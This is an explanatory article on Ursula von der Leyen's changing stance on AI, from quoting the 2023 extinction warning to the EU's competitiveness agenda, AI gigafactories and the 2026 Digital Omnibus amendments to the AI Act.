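# Ursula von der Leyen on AI: from the extinction warning of 2023 to the competitiveness agenda

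## The extinction warning of September 2023

Ursula von der Leyen is a German politician who has led the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, since December 2019. Speaking to the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted a warning about human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). Over the next two years she came to speak about AI mainly in terms of investment, European independence and lighter rules. In September 2026 she backed calls to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

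### The office, the law and the warning

Von der Leyen was German defence minister before she moved to Brussels, and she belongs to the centre-right European People's Party. Maurice (2025), an analyst at the European Policy Centre think tank, judges that she began her second term in December 2024 as one of the strongest presidents in the Commission's history. Much of that strength lies in setting the agenda. The Commission drafts and proposes EU laws, and its President has a large say in which come first. But the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, in which national governments sit, must pass these laws, and both can rewrite a proposal heavily.

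Each September the President reviews the Commission's work and announces new initiatives in a State of the Union address to the Parliament in Strasbourg. The 2023 address was the last before the European elections of June 2024. The historian Klaus Larres, one of nine commentators in the Wilson Center's *2023 State of the Union Address by President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023), saw it as a bid for a second term.

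In September 2023, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament followed in June 2023 (Radel-Cormann, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*, 2024). Negotiators were working on a common text, and their next round was set for 2 October (Mangin, *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*). The law is meant to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights (European Union, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024, Article 1). It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties, and most other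 systems carry none.

The risk of extinction had little place in this scheme. Brando Benifei, one of the members of Parliament leading work on the law, acknowledged in July 2023 that existential risks were real but did not want them "over-debated". "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios," he told Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*.

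The warning that von der Leyen quoted dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The CAIS statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people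 who disagreed on all three could sign it, and a politician could quote it without taking a position on any of them.

Two days after it appeared, von der Leyen met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The week before, Altman had threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act and then backed down, according to The Business Standard's *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*. A TechCrunch report, which survives in a reworded copy as AIPressRoom's *EU to let ‘accountable’ AI startups prepare fashions on its supercomputers*, suggested that this meeting might explain her sudden interest in extinction. The timing fits, but there is no other evidence for it. By 10 September, at the G20 summit in New Delhi, she was already making part of her argument. Von der Leyen (2023) said in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* that it was telling that even AI's makers were asking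 politicians to regulate it.

### The AI passage of the address

Three days later, on 13 September, von der Leyen turned to AI after praising the EU's new laws on online platforms. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) first said that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and help with climate change. She added, "But we also should not underestimate the very real threats," and read out the CAIS statement in full, attributing it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" without naming the organisation behind it.

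Von der Leyen added that AI was accessible, powerful and open to military as well as civilian use, and that it was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated". This left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly, she said, so Europe and its partners should lead the way on a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

The guardrails were essentially the AI Act. Von der Leyen called it "the world's first comprehensive pro-innovation AI law", presented it as a blueprint for other countries and asked the Parliament and the Council to adopt it as soon as possible. For governance, she proposed a global panel modelled on the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science for policymakers. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would sit on the panel and study the risks of AI and its benefits for humanity.

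Under the third pillar, von der Leyen offered to open the EU's public supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models, and to work with companies on voluntary commitments to the principles of the AI Act before it took effect. She cited as a precedent seven large American firms that had already agreed to voluntary rules on safety and security. All of this was meant to lead to minimum global standards.

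Start-ups already had some access to the machines through a general application procedure. The Commission now planned a faster track for them, which Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said would cut training times from months or years to days or weeks. In January 2024 the plan became part of a package for start-ups, which the European Commission announced in *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024).

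### What she committed herself to

Von der Leyen quoted the extinction warning but never restated it as her own belief. She gave no probability of extinction and did not describe how AI might cause it. However, she introduced the quotation with her own sentence about "very real threats" and concluded from it that time was short, which seems to go beyond neutral reporting of what some experts thought. She probably found the warning credible enough to present to the Parliament as a reason to act quickly, and left others to judge the size of the risk.

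Her proposals were much more modest than the warning. The CAIS signatories wanted to make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Von der Leyen's "number one priority", in the same passage, was for AI to develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", a goal that applies to problems such as biased hiring tools at least as well as to extinction. Of her proposals, only the global panel would have helped establish how large the extreme risks were. Nothing in the speech would have limited how powerful a model could become.

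Von der Leyen spent far more of the address on competitiveness than on AI risk. She promised proposals to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25 per cent and pointed to an independent competitiveness check on every new law. Just before the digital section, she announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on the future of European competitiveness. The report appeared a year later and did much to shape her second term. The nine Wilson Center commentators focused on the economy, China, Ukraine and enlargement, and none discussed the extinction warning.

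### How people received it

People who followed AI policy noticed the warning, because EU work on AI safety had until then dealt with more immediate harms such as discrimination, disinformation and physical accidents. Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, welcomed the passage. Its head of strategy, Andrea Miotti, told TechCrunch that with such stakes regions should not compete for an economic edge, and that governments should instead stop the spread of dangerous AI and flatten the growth of its capabilities. Von der Leyen had proposed neither measure, and economic competition between regions was a main theme of her speech.

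In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE praised the plans to cut bureaucracy and the choice of Draghi. It objected only to the "pessimistic portrayal of AI", as it regarded AI as a driver of competitiveness and a solution to the climate crisis.

Other critics thought that she had adopted the AI industry's narrative. Daniela Tafani posted the passage to an Italian mailing list under the heading *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"* and called it a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which companies win over the authority meant to control them. Kayser-Bril (2026) later made the argument at more length in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies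 emphasize future catastrophe to make present harms look small and to present themselves as the only ones able to control their products. He counts the address as a success for that strategy, noting that von der Leyen praised the American firms' voluntary rules moments after the quotation. He adds that she pushed to weaken the AI Act "a few months later".

This is partly right. Several of the signatories ran the companies that the law would bind, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reports in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* that 86 per cent of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But in the same passage von der Leyen asked for a binding law, and quickly. The lobbying that the group complained about that autumn also opposed rules for the largest models, the rules that a fear of extinction would most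 obviously justify. The "few months" is wrong, because the Commission proposed loosening the AI Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

### Bletchley Park and the AI Act deal

Von der Leyen returned to the subject on 2 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, which the British government had convened. Her prepared text does not contain the word "extinction", but her first comparison was with nuclear physics, which had given the world both a source of energy and the atomic bomb. She concluded that scientists must be independent, with the means to evaluate the risks of AI and the freedom to speak about them. She admitted in the *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023) that she did not know how close machines that can reason were. She noted that some people said five years and others disagreed, though she was more forthcoming about her own view in 2025.

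This speech was more exact than the September address about what a safety system would need. She listed four elements:

- independent scientists with public funding and access to supercomputers
- internationally accepted procedures for testing AI safety
- routine reporting and follow-up of every significant incident, as in aviation
- an international system of alerts, fed by trusted observers

Von der Leyen also argued that developers should bear more responsibility the more capable and risky their models were. Because "complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested", she said, developers had to act swiftly on problems before and after release. She wanted public authorities to have binding rules and powers to intervene where self-regulation failed. For the most advanced models, she suggested a European AI Office to oversee developers and enforce the common rules across the 27 member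 states. However, she said the AI Act should regulate "only" the high risks.

By then it was unclear whether the law would cover such models at all. France, Germany and Italy were resisting rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, but France and Germany kept pressing for looser requirements into the new year.

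The deal kept the rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, providers of very powerful models "that could pose systemic risks" would have to evaluate them, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, manage the risks and monitor serious incidents. A new AI Office would enforce these duties, and a panel of independent scientists would issue alerts. Much of von der Leyen's Bletchley list had thus entered European law, though the negotiators had been discussing parts of it before she spoke.

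The AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and able to spread at scale. In the law's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists examples, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". People who fear extinction from AI commonly have these dangers in mind. But the list also includes bias and disinformation, and the largest event it describes is a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, community or field of activity. The Act entered into force on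 1 August 2024, and the duties for models with systemic risk began to apply a year later.

Von der Leyen (2023) said in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* that the agreement "focuses regulation on identifiable risks" and opens the way for innovation. She mentioned the supercomputers, more than €1 billion a year for AI research and innovation, and about 100 companies interested in complying early. She did not present the deal as an answer to the warning she had quoted three months before, and she mentioned neither extinction nor the new duties for the most powerful models.

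### The global panel

The proposal for an IPCC for AI faded first from von der Leyen's own speeches. At Bletchley Park, she described it as something she had had in mind that summer, before intense debate in the G7 and elsewhere made the need clearer. She offered her four elements instead.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly approved the terms of a body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes. Its 40 members come from every region of the world, and its co-chairs are Bengio, who had signed the CAIS statement, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Von der Leyen wanted technology companies to take part, whereas the United Nations requires members to serve in a personal capacity, independent of any company or government. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before governments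 met in Geneva to discuss it. According to the summary by IISD (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

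## The turn to competitiveness, 2024 to February 2025

### Davos and the programme for a second term

Von der Leyen spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, a month after the deal on the AI Act. The forum's yearly survey of global risks had just placed AI among the main dangers of the coming decade. Von der Leyen (2024), in *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full*, acknowledged this in a sentence and moved on to the benefits. She said AI was "also a very significant opportunity" and described herself as "a tech optimist" who knew as a trained doctor that AI was already changing healthcare.

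She spent far more of the passage on the economic argument. She argued that AI could raise productivity at unprecedented speed, that first movers would benefit, and that "the global race is already on", so Europe's competitiveness depended on how widely its companies used the technology. She said Europe had nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience, a greater concentration than in the United States or China, and industrial data of unrivalled quality. She renewed her offer of supercomputer time to start-ups and compared it to Microsoft running ChatGPT on its own machines.

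At Davos, von der Leyen focused most on the danger of disinformation, which the survey ranked as the top risk for the next two years. She did not mention extinction. She described the AI Act as a law about high-risk cases such as real-time biometric identification, and said it builds trust and so lets companies innovate "in all other fields". She did not mention the Act's new duties for the most powerful models.

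Six months later, von der Leyen set out her programme for a second term in *Europe's Choice* (2024). She placed AI in a chapter on productivity and dealt with safety in one sentence, saying that Europe was "already leading the way" on making AI safer and on tackling "the risks stemming from its misuse". The next sentence began "We must now focus our efforts" and set the new goal of global leadership in AI innovation. This treats safety as work that is already going well. The only danger she named was misuse, which does not cover a system that escapes human control, a possibility the AI Act's preamble lists among the systemic risks.

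The Guidelines promised four things for AI:

- "AI Factories", which would give start-ups and industry tailored supercomputing capacity, within 100 days
- an "Apply AI" strategy for industry and public services
- a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in the manner of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva
- a strategy to make data easier for companies to share

Von der Leyen also promised to enforce the digital laws of her first term and did not propose to reopen the AI Act. But she wanted every commissioner to reduce administrative burdens and a vice-president to "stress-test" the whole body of EU law. These demands made later changes to the Act easier to justify.

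### The Draghi report

The European Commission published Mario Draghi's report, *The future of European competitiveness*, on 9 September 2024. Its argument on AI starts from productivity per hour, which in Europe had almost reached the American level by 1995 but has since fallen below 80 per cent of it. Draghi mainly blames Europe's failure to exploit the first digital revolution. Excluding the technology sector, productivity growth over the past twenty years was about the same in Europe and the United States. He sees AI as a second chance, though Europe is starting from behind.

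Around 70 per cent of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, though ANSA (2024) quoted 73 per cent. American companies attract 61 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent. Three American firms hold over 65 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European operator has 2 per cent. Adoption is also slow, with 30 per cent of large EU businesses and only 7 per cent of small and medium-sized ones using AI in 2023. Draghi cites estimates that the cost of training a frontier model had doubled or tripled every year for eight years and could reach $10 billion by the end of the decade.

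Draghi argued that the larger gains would come from using AI in industries where Europe was already strong, such as cars, pharmaceuticals and energy, although he admitted that estimates of its effect on overall productivity were uncertain. He did not think Europe had to lead in developing the most advanced AI. The detailed second volume of his report still warned of the EU "becoming completely dependent on AI models developed abroad", according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*.

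Draghi attributes part of the lag to regulation. He counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators in digital networks. He objects that many of the laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible risks. He argues that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young companies may stay out of the EU. His example is the AI Act, which places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold some leading models already exceeded.

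This is the weakest part of his case on AI. The Act had entered into force only five weeks before the report, so it can hardly explain where developers had built their models since 2017. The count of regulators covers digital networks in general, and Draghi does not estimate the cost of the burden in that passage. When he explains the funding gap, he gives more weight to Europe's fragmented market, which leaves start-ups with less room to grow and so less need for capital. His example, the computing threshold, serves to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and the duties attached to it are the part of the Act closest to the warning that von der Leyen had quoted a year earlier.

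Draghi wrote about a different danger, job losses. He noted that almost 70 per cent of European workers surveyed favoured government limits on AI to protect employment, and warned that AI could undermine Europe's social model without a strong focus on skills.

### What she took from Draghi

The Commission's factsheet *One year of The Draghi Report* (2025) says that Draghi's most pressing recommendations directly inspired 90 per cent of the "flagship" measures in its new economic strategy. Its page on the report adds that the Commission's Political Guidelines reflect many of his recommendations. But von der Leyen published the Guidelines seven weeks before the report, saying only that she would draw on it. Either she knew of his ideas early or, as the Davos speech suggests, she was already moving in the same direction. The report did not start the change, but it gave her figures and an authority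 to cite.

Other pressures pushed in the same direction. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025) reports that business and trade union representatives had called for an industrial deal in February 2024, and that fears of industrial decline were central to public debate before the European elections. In January 2025, back in Davos, von der Leyen told her audience that "the race is on" in AI, clean technology, quantum computing and space, according to ERA Portal Austria's *President von der Leyen announces joint EU plan for decarbonisation & competitiveness* (2025).

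Later that month the Commission adopted the Competitiveness Compass, its economic plan for the next five years. The Brussels Times' *European Commission unveils 'competitiveness compass' in response to Draghi report* reported that von der Leyen presented it as a way to turn Draghi's recommendations into measures, with a particular focus on AI. The plan's three main aims are to close the innovation gap, cut emissions without losing competitiveness, and make supplies more secure. AI comes under the first aim, as a technology for Europe to develop and adopt rather than a source of danger.

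Two of Draghi's proposals fitted what von der Leyen already wanted. He recommended much more public computing power for training AI models, which her Guidelines had already promised through the AI Factories, and the larger gigafactories of 2025 went further. He also called for bringing AI into ten strategic industries, which resembles the Apply AI strategy she had announced in July. She took up his complaint about the burden of regulation but not his pessimism, and at this stage she named no article of the AI Act that she wanted to change.

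### The Paris speech

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, following the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) still called it "the third Summit on AI safety". She said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork and built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe", that this one was about action, and that Europe needed to "act and accelerate".

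In Paris, von der Leyen noted that three new generations of more powerful models had come out since the first summit, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. In September 2023 she had concluded from similar observations that there was little time left to put guardrails in place. The evidence of rapid progress had since become stronger, but she now used it mainly as a reason to invest, arguing that Europe had to decide where it wanted AI to take it and then get there faster.

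Much of the speech answered the complaint that Europe was late. "I disagree," she said. "Because the AI race is far from over." She argued that the frontier kept moving, so leadership was "still up for grabs", and that adoption, where she thought Europe could lead, had barely begun in the main sectors of the economy. Her view was close to Draghi's on industrial AI, but much more optimistic than his judgment that Europe looked set to fall further behind in digital technology.

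Von der Leyen argued that Europe should build on its own strengths rather than copy its rivals. She described a "distinct European brand of AI" based on using Europe's industrial data for complex applications, bringing together talent from different countries and sectors, and embracing open-source software, which others can freely use and modify. As evidence, she said the number of European start-ups worth more than $1 billion had grown tenfold in a few years, but she did not say how many were AI companies.

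Besides growth, her reasons for investing in AI were that it could strengthen security and public health and make knowledge more widely available. She wanted developers to compete on ideas rather than on their access to chips or "the size of their financial firepower". She said the gigafactories would do for AI what CERN had done for physics, by providing public infrastructure that researchers and companies could share.

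Midway through this plan, von der Leyen returned to safety, saying that AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe" and that this was the purpose of the AI Act. She defended the Act largely on economic grounds, saying that it replaced 27 sets of national rules with one for a market of 450 million people and that safety was "in the interest of business". She acknowledged that the rules had to become easier and said, "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She gave no details, and the Commission did not propose its changes until that November, in the Digital Omnibus.

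JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked heavy regulation of AI at the same summit, and some reporters thought that von der Leyen was following the United States. Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, wrote that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington", and Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, described an attempt to shed the EU's reputation as a regulator. American pressure may have influenced the tone and timing of the policy, but it cannot have been the origin, because von der Leyen had promised to cut reporting duties in 2023 and to simplify EU law in July 2024, before Donald Trump's return to office. The plan to build European computing power also fits poorly with the view that she was siding with Washington.

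### InvestAI in numbers

The main announcement in Paris was InvestAI, which was to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Investors and companies had pledged €150 billion of this through a private scheme, the European AI Champions Initiative. More than 60 European companies, among them Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral AI, had backed the initiative the day before, according to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025). Von der Leyen promised to "top up" these pledges with €50 billion.

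The €200 billion total included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The Commission then planned four sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly four times as many as in the AI Factories under construction. The first EU contributions were to come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for technology. So the €200 billion was a target for combined public and private investment, and only a small part of it was new public money.

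The European Conservative, a magazine critical of Brussels, pointed out at the time that the exact origin of the funds was not yet known. Von der Leyen had tried to answer such doubts in advance in the speech, saying that the EU was investing €10 billion in 12 AI Factories and that "This is not a promise – it is happening right now". She called it the largest public investment in AI in the world and expected it to attract more than ten times as much private money.

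That defence concerned the older, smaller programme, and even for that programme the figures are hard to reconcile. Slides from EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, list 19 AI Factories in 16 countries and an investment of €2.6 billion. The €10 billion probably also covers supercomputers and other spending.

### The gigafactories by late 2026

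In September 2025 von der Leyen called the private sector's response to the gigafactory plan "overwhelming". Regulation 2026/150 created a legal basis for supporting gigafactories at the beginning of 2026, but the formal call for tenders opened only on 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 AI chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three. That comes to at least 600,000 chips, which would more than double the EU's computing power for AI, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

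The planned investment in the gigafactories is now €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and member states and at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission expects about two private euros for each public one, whereas von der Leyen had spoken in Paris of more than ten for the AI Factories.

Little of the public share is certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by a think tank that works on digital policy, breaks it down as follows:

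| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | committed |
| Member states, first phase | at least €1 billion | required to match the EU's share |
| EU budget after 2027 | €4 billion | depends on the next long-term budget |

The consortium that wins a contract must finance and build the site without upfront public money, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion. In return, the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once the site is running. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. According to the tender documents, this gives operators "exceptional revenue predictability" and so makes private investment less risky. This is the Commission's best answer to the charge that most of the money is other people's, but it works only if the operators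 can sell the remaining capacity.

The search for customers could also undermine the aim of independence. Open Future notes that large foreign cloud companies may be main customers in the early years, and that the services they run at the sites may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Bidders must show how they would broaden their customer base over time. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American chipmakers AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). European sites would give the EU more control over who gets computing time, but they would still depend on American hardware suppliers.

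The money may also address the wrong problem. *Competitiveness the European way* (2026), published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, argues that AI's economic effect comes mainly from its spread through ordinary firms rather than from breakthroughs at the frontier. Von der Leyen said much the same in Paris. But the gigafactories are built around very large models, and they will help a small manufacturer only if someone turns those models into tools it can use.

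Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen member states have joined the procurement. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites, according to Haeck (2026) in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. In November, Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton teamed up on a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to Stan (2026) in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

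Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. A week before then, the organisers extended the deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. The call is still open, so the EU has not chosen any consortium or site, and nobody has begun building under a gigafactory contract. The original timetable set awards for early 2027, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for operation, more than three years after the Paris speech.

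## Lighter AI rules and a forecast of human-level reasoning, 2025

### The pressure for a delay

In Paris, von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape without naming the rules she had in mind. In its 2025 work programme, published the same week, the Commission proposed to simplify overlaps between the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Commission also announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, a 2022 proposal on which Parliament and Council had not yet agreed.

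The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue for damages. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The AI Act lacks these provisions because it mainly sets duties for authorities to enforce. The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still rely on national law and on the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software.

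Companies wanted changes to the AI Act itself. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led industry calls for simplification since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June. In July the heads of major European companies asked von der Leyen in an open letter for a two-year pause, according to Cooley's *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* (2025). In September Draghi called for a narrower pause, covering the rules for high-risk systems, until their drawbacks were clearer. In October the national leaders asked for further simplification, including of digital law.

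### What the Digital Omnibus proposed

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The package also covers data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks, but the changes to the AI Act formed a separate bill. The Commission justified these changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) by saying that member states were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules for high-risk systems, and that the technical standards that turn the law's broad duties into concrete requirements were missing.

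The Commission therefore wanted to delay these rules until companies had the standards and guidance they needed. According to its slides for national officials, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, would apply six months after the Commission decided that enough support was available. The rules for AI built into products, such as medical devices, would apply twelve months after the decision. If the Commission never made that decision, the rules would still apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the longest possible delays were 16 months and 12 months.

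Other changes would have been permanent. The bill would have:

- replaced companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI with a duty on the Commission and governments to promote such knowledge
- ended the registration of systems that work in high-risk areas but that their providers consider harmless
- extended reliefs for small firms to somewhat larger ones, an additional 8,250 companies according to the European Commission's *Digital Package*
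- allowed developers to process sensitive personal data in order to find and correct bias

The Commission estimated that the AI bill would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature".

The Digital Omnibus loosened the rules for recruitment, policing and medical devices, but not the part of the law closest to the warning of 2023. It kept the bans and the duties for general-purpose models, including the stricter ones for models with systemic risk. It also kept the computing threshold that Draghi had criticised. The Commission proposed to strengthen the AI Office, which would supervise AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

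### What Parliament and Council agreed

Negotiators failed to reach a deal in April 2026, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, but reached one on 7 May after nine hours of talks. The Parliament's two lead committees backed the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first rules for high-risk systems would have applied.

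| Duties | Original date | Proposal of November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | twelve months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | six more months | 2 December 2026 |
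| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | no change | no change |

Parliament and Council dropped the condition and fixed the deadlines at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Companies therefore get the longest delay possible under that proposal.

The final law is stricter than the proposal on some points. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives companies less time to start marking AI-generated content. It also keeps a duty on companies to train their staff, though they now have to support AI literacy rather than ensure it, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law is more lenient on machinery. The Council's statement, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, says that the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery,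 although the Commission can add safety requirements for AI through the separate machinery law.

The timetable for the most capable models did not change. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained full powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and require companies to reduce risks. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the new law as a broad pause in AI regulation.

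### Her reasons and the critics' objections

Von der Leyen justified simplification mainly by its benefits for business. In *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2025) said, "To protect jobs, we need to make business in Europe easier." She said the Commission had heard this from every industry it consulted, from cars to chemicals. She estimated that the simplification packages already proposed would save €8 billion a year, and she promised another package on digital law. She also linked simplification to the obstacles Draghi had identified.

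Her argument and the one in the bill lead to different policies. If the problem is missing standards, the rules can apply in full after a delay. If the rules themselves cost too much, Europe needs fewer of them. For high-risk systems, the final law mostly follows the first argument. White & Case point out that companies have gained time but must still do substantially the same work. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to go further, and welcomed a delay because Parliament and Council could then examine, without a deadline, whether the Act works in practice and where to change it.

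Civil society groups objected to both the delay and the permanent changes. EPR's *European Commission AI Act simplification package* cites the digital rights network EDRi among those who warned that the package could weaken oversight and transparency and postpone the high-risk rules without a clear timeline. Others saw the package as a concession to large technology companies. *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) reported that the proposal followed "Big Tech pushback", and Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) quoted the same criticism of the final deal.

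The Commission replied that it was simplifying the rules "without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". It argued that the bill did not change which systems the Act covers or the main requirements for them. After the deal, the Commission again said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the benefits for safety and fundamental rights would remain.

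This is a fair description of the law as it will stand in 2028, but a less fair one of the period before then. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original timetable promised. The Commission could answer that rules without standards or authorities would have protected that applicant poorly. The objection to the proposal to end registration is harder to answer, because outsiders would have had more difficulty checking companies that declared their own systems harmless. The complaint about an unclear timeline was also reasonable, since the start of the rules depended on a Commission decision, but the fixed dates largely resolved that problem.

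The charge that the Commission gave in to "Big Tech" fits only part of the evidence. European companies also asked for the pause, and the duties that the Commission left unchanged affect the largest American developers most.

### The forecast of May 2025

While the Commission was preparing these changes, von der Leyen made her boldest statement about the progress of AI. On 20 May 2025, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that now "we expect this to happen already next year".

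In Paris three months earlier, von der Leyen had attributed this expectation only to "some". In May she said "we", without explaining whom she meant or what the forecast was based on.

She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget and drew no conclusion about safety from it. The EU fixes its long-term budget years in advance, and she said that 90 per cent of the money was allocated from the start, with less than 4 per cent left for unforeseen needs. AI was her first example of a change that nobody had planned for, and natural disasters were her second. Her argument would hold even if AI reached human reasoning in 2036 rather than 2026, since a budget should leave room for surprises.

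The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, asked the Commission for the evidence. About three months later the Commission answered that it had relied on its departments' professional knowledge and scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The ICCL later complained to the European Ombudsman that the reply contained a link pointing to ChatGPT, and accused the Commission of using the chatbot in public documents without saying so.

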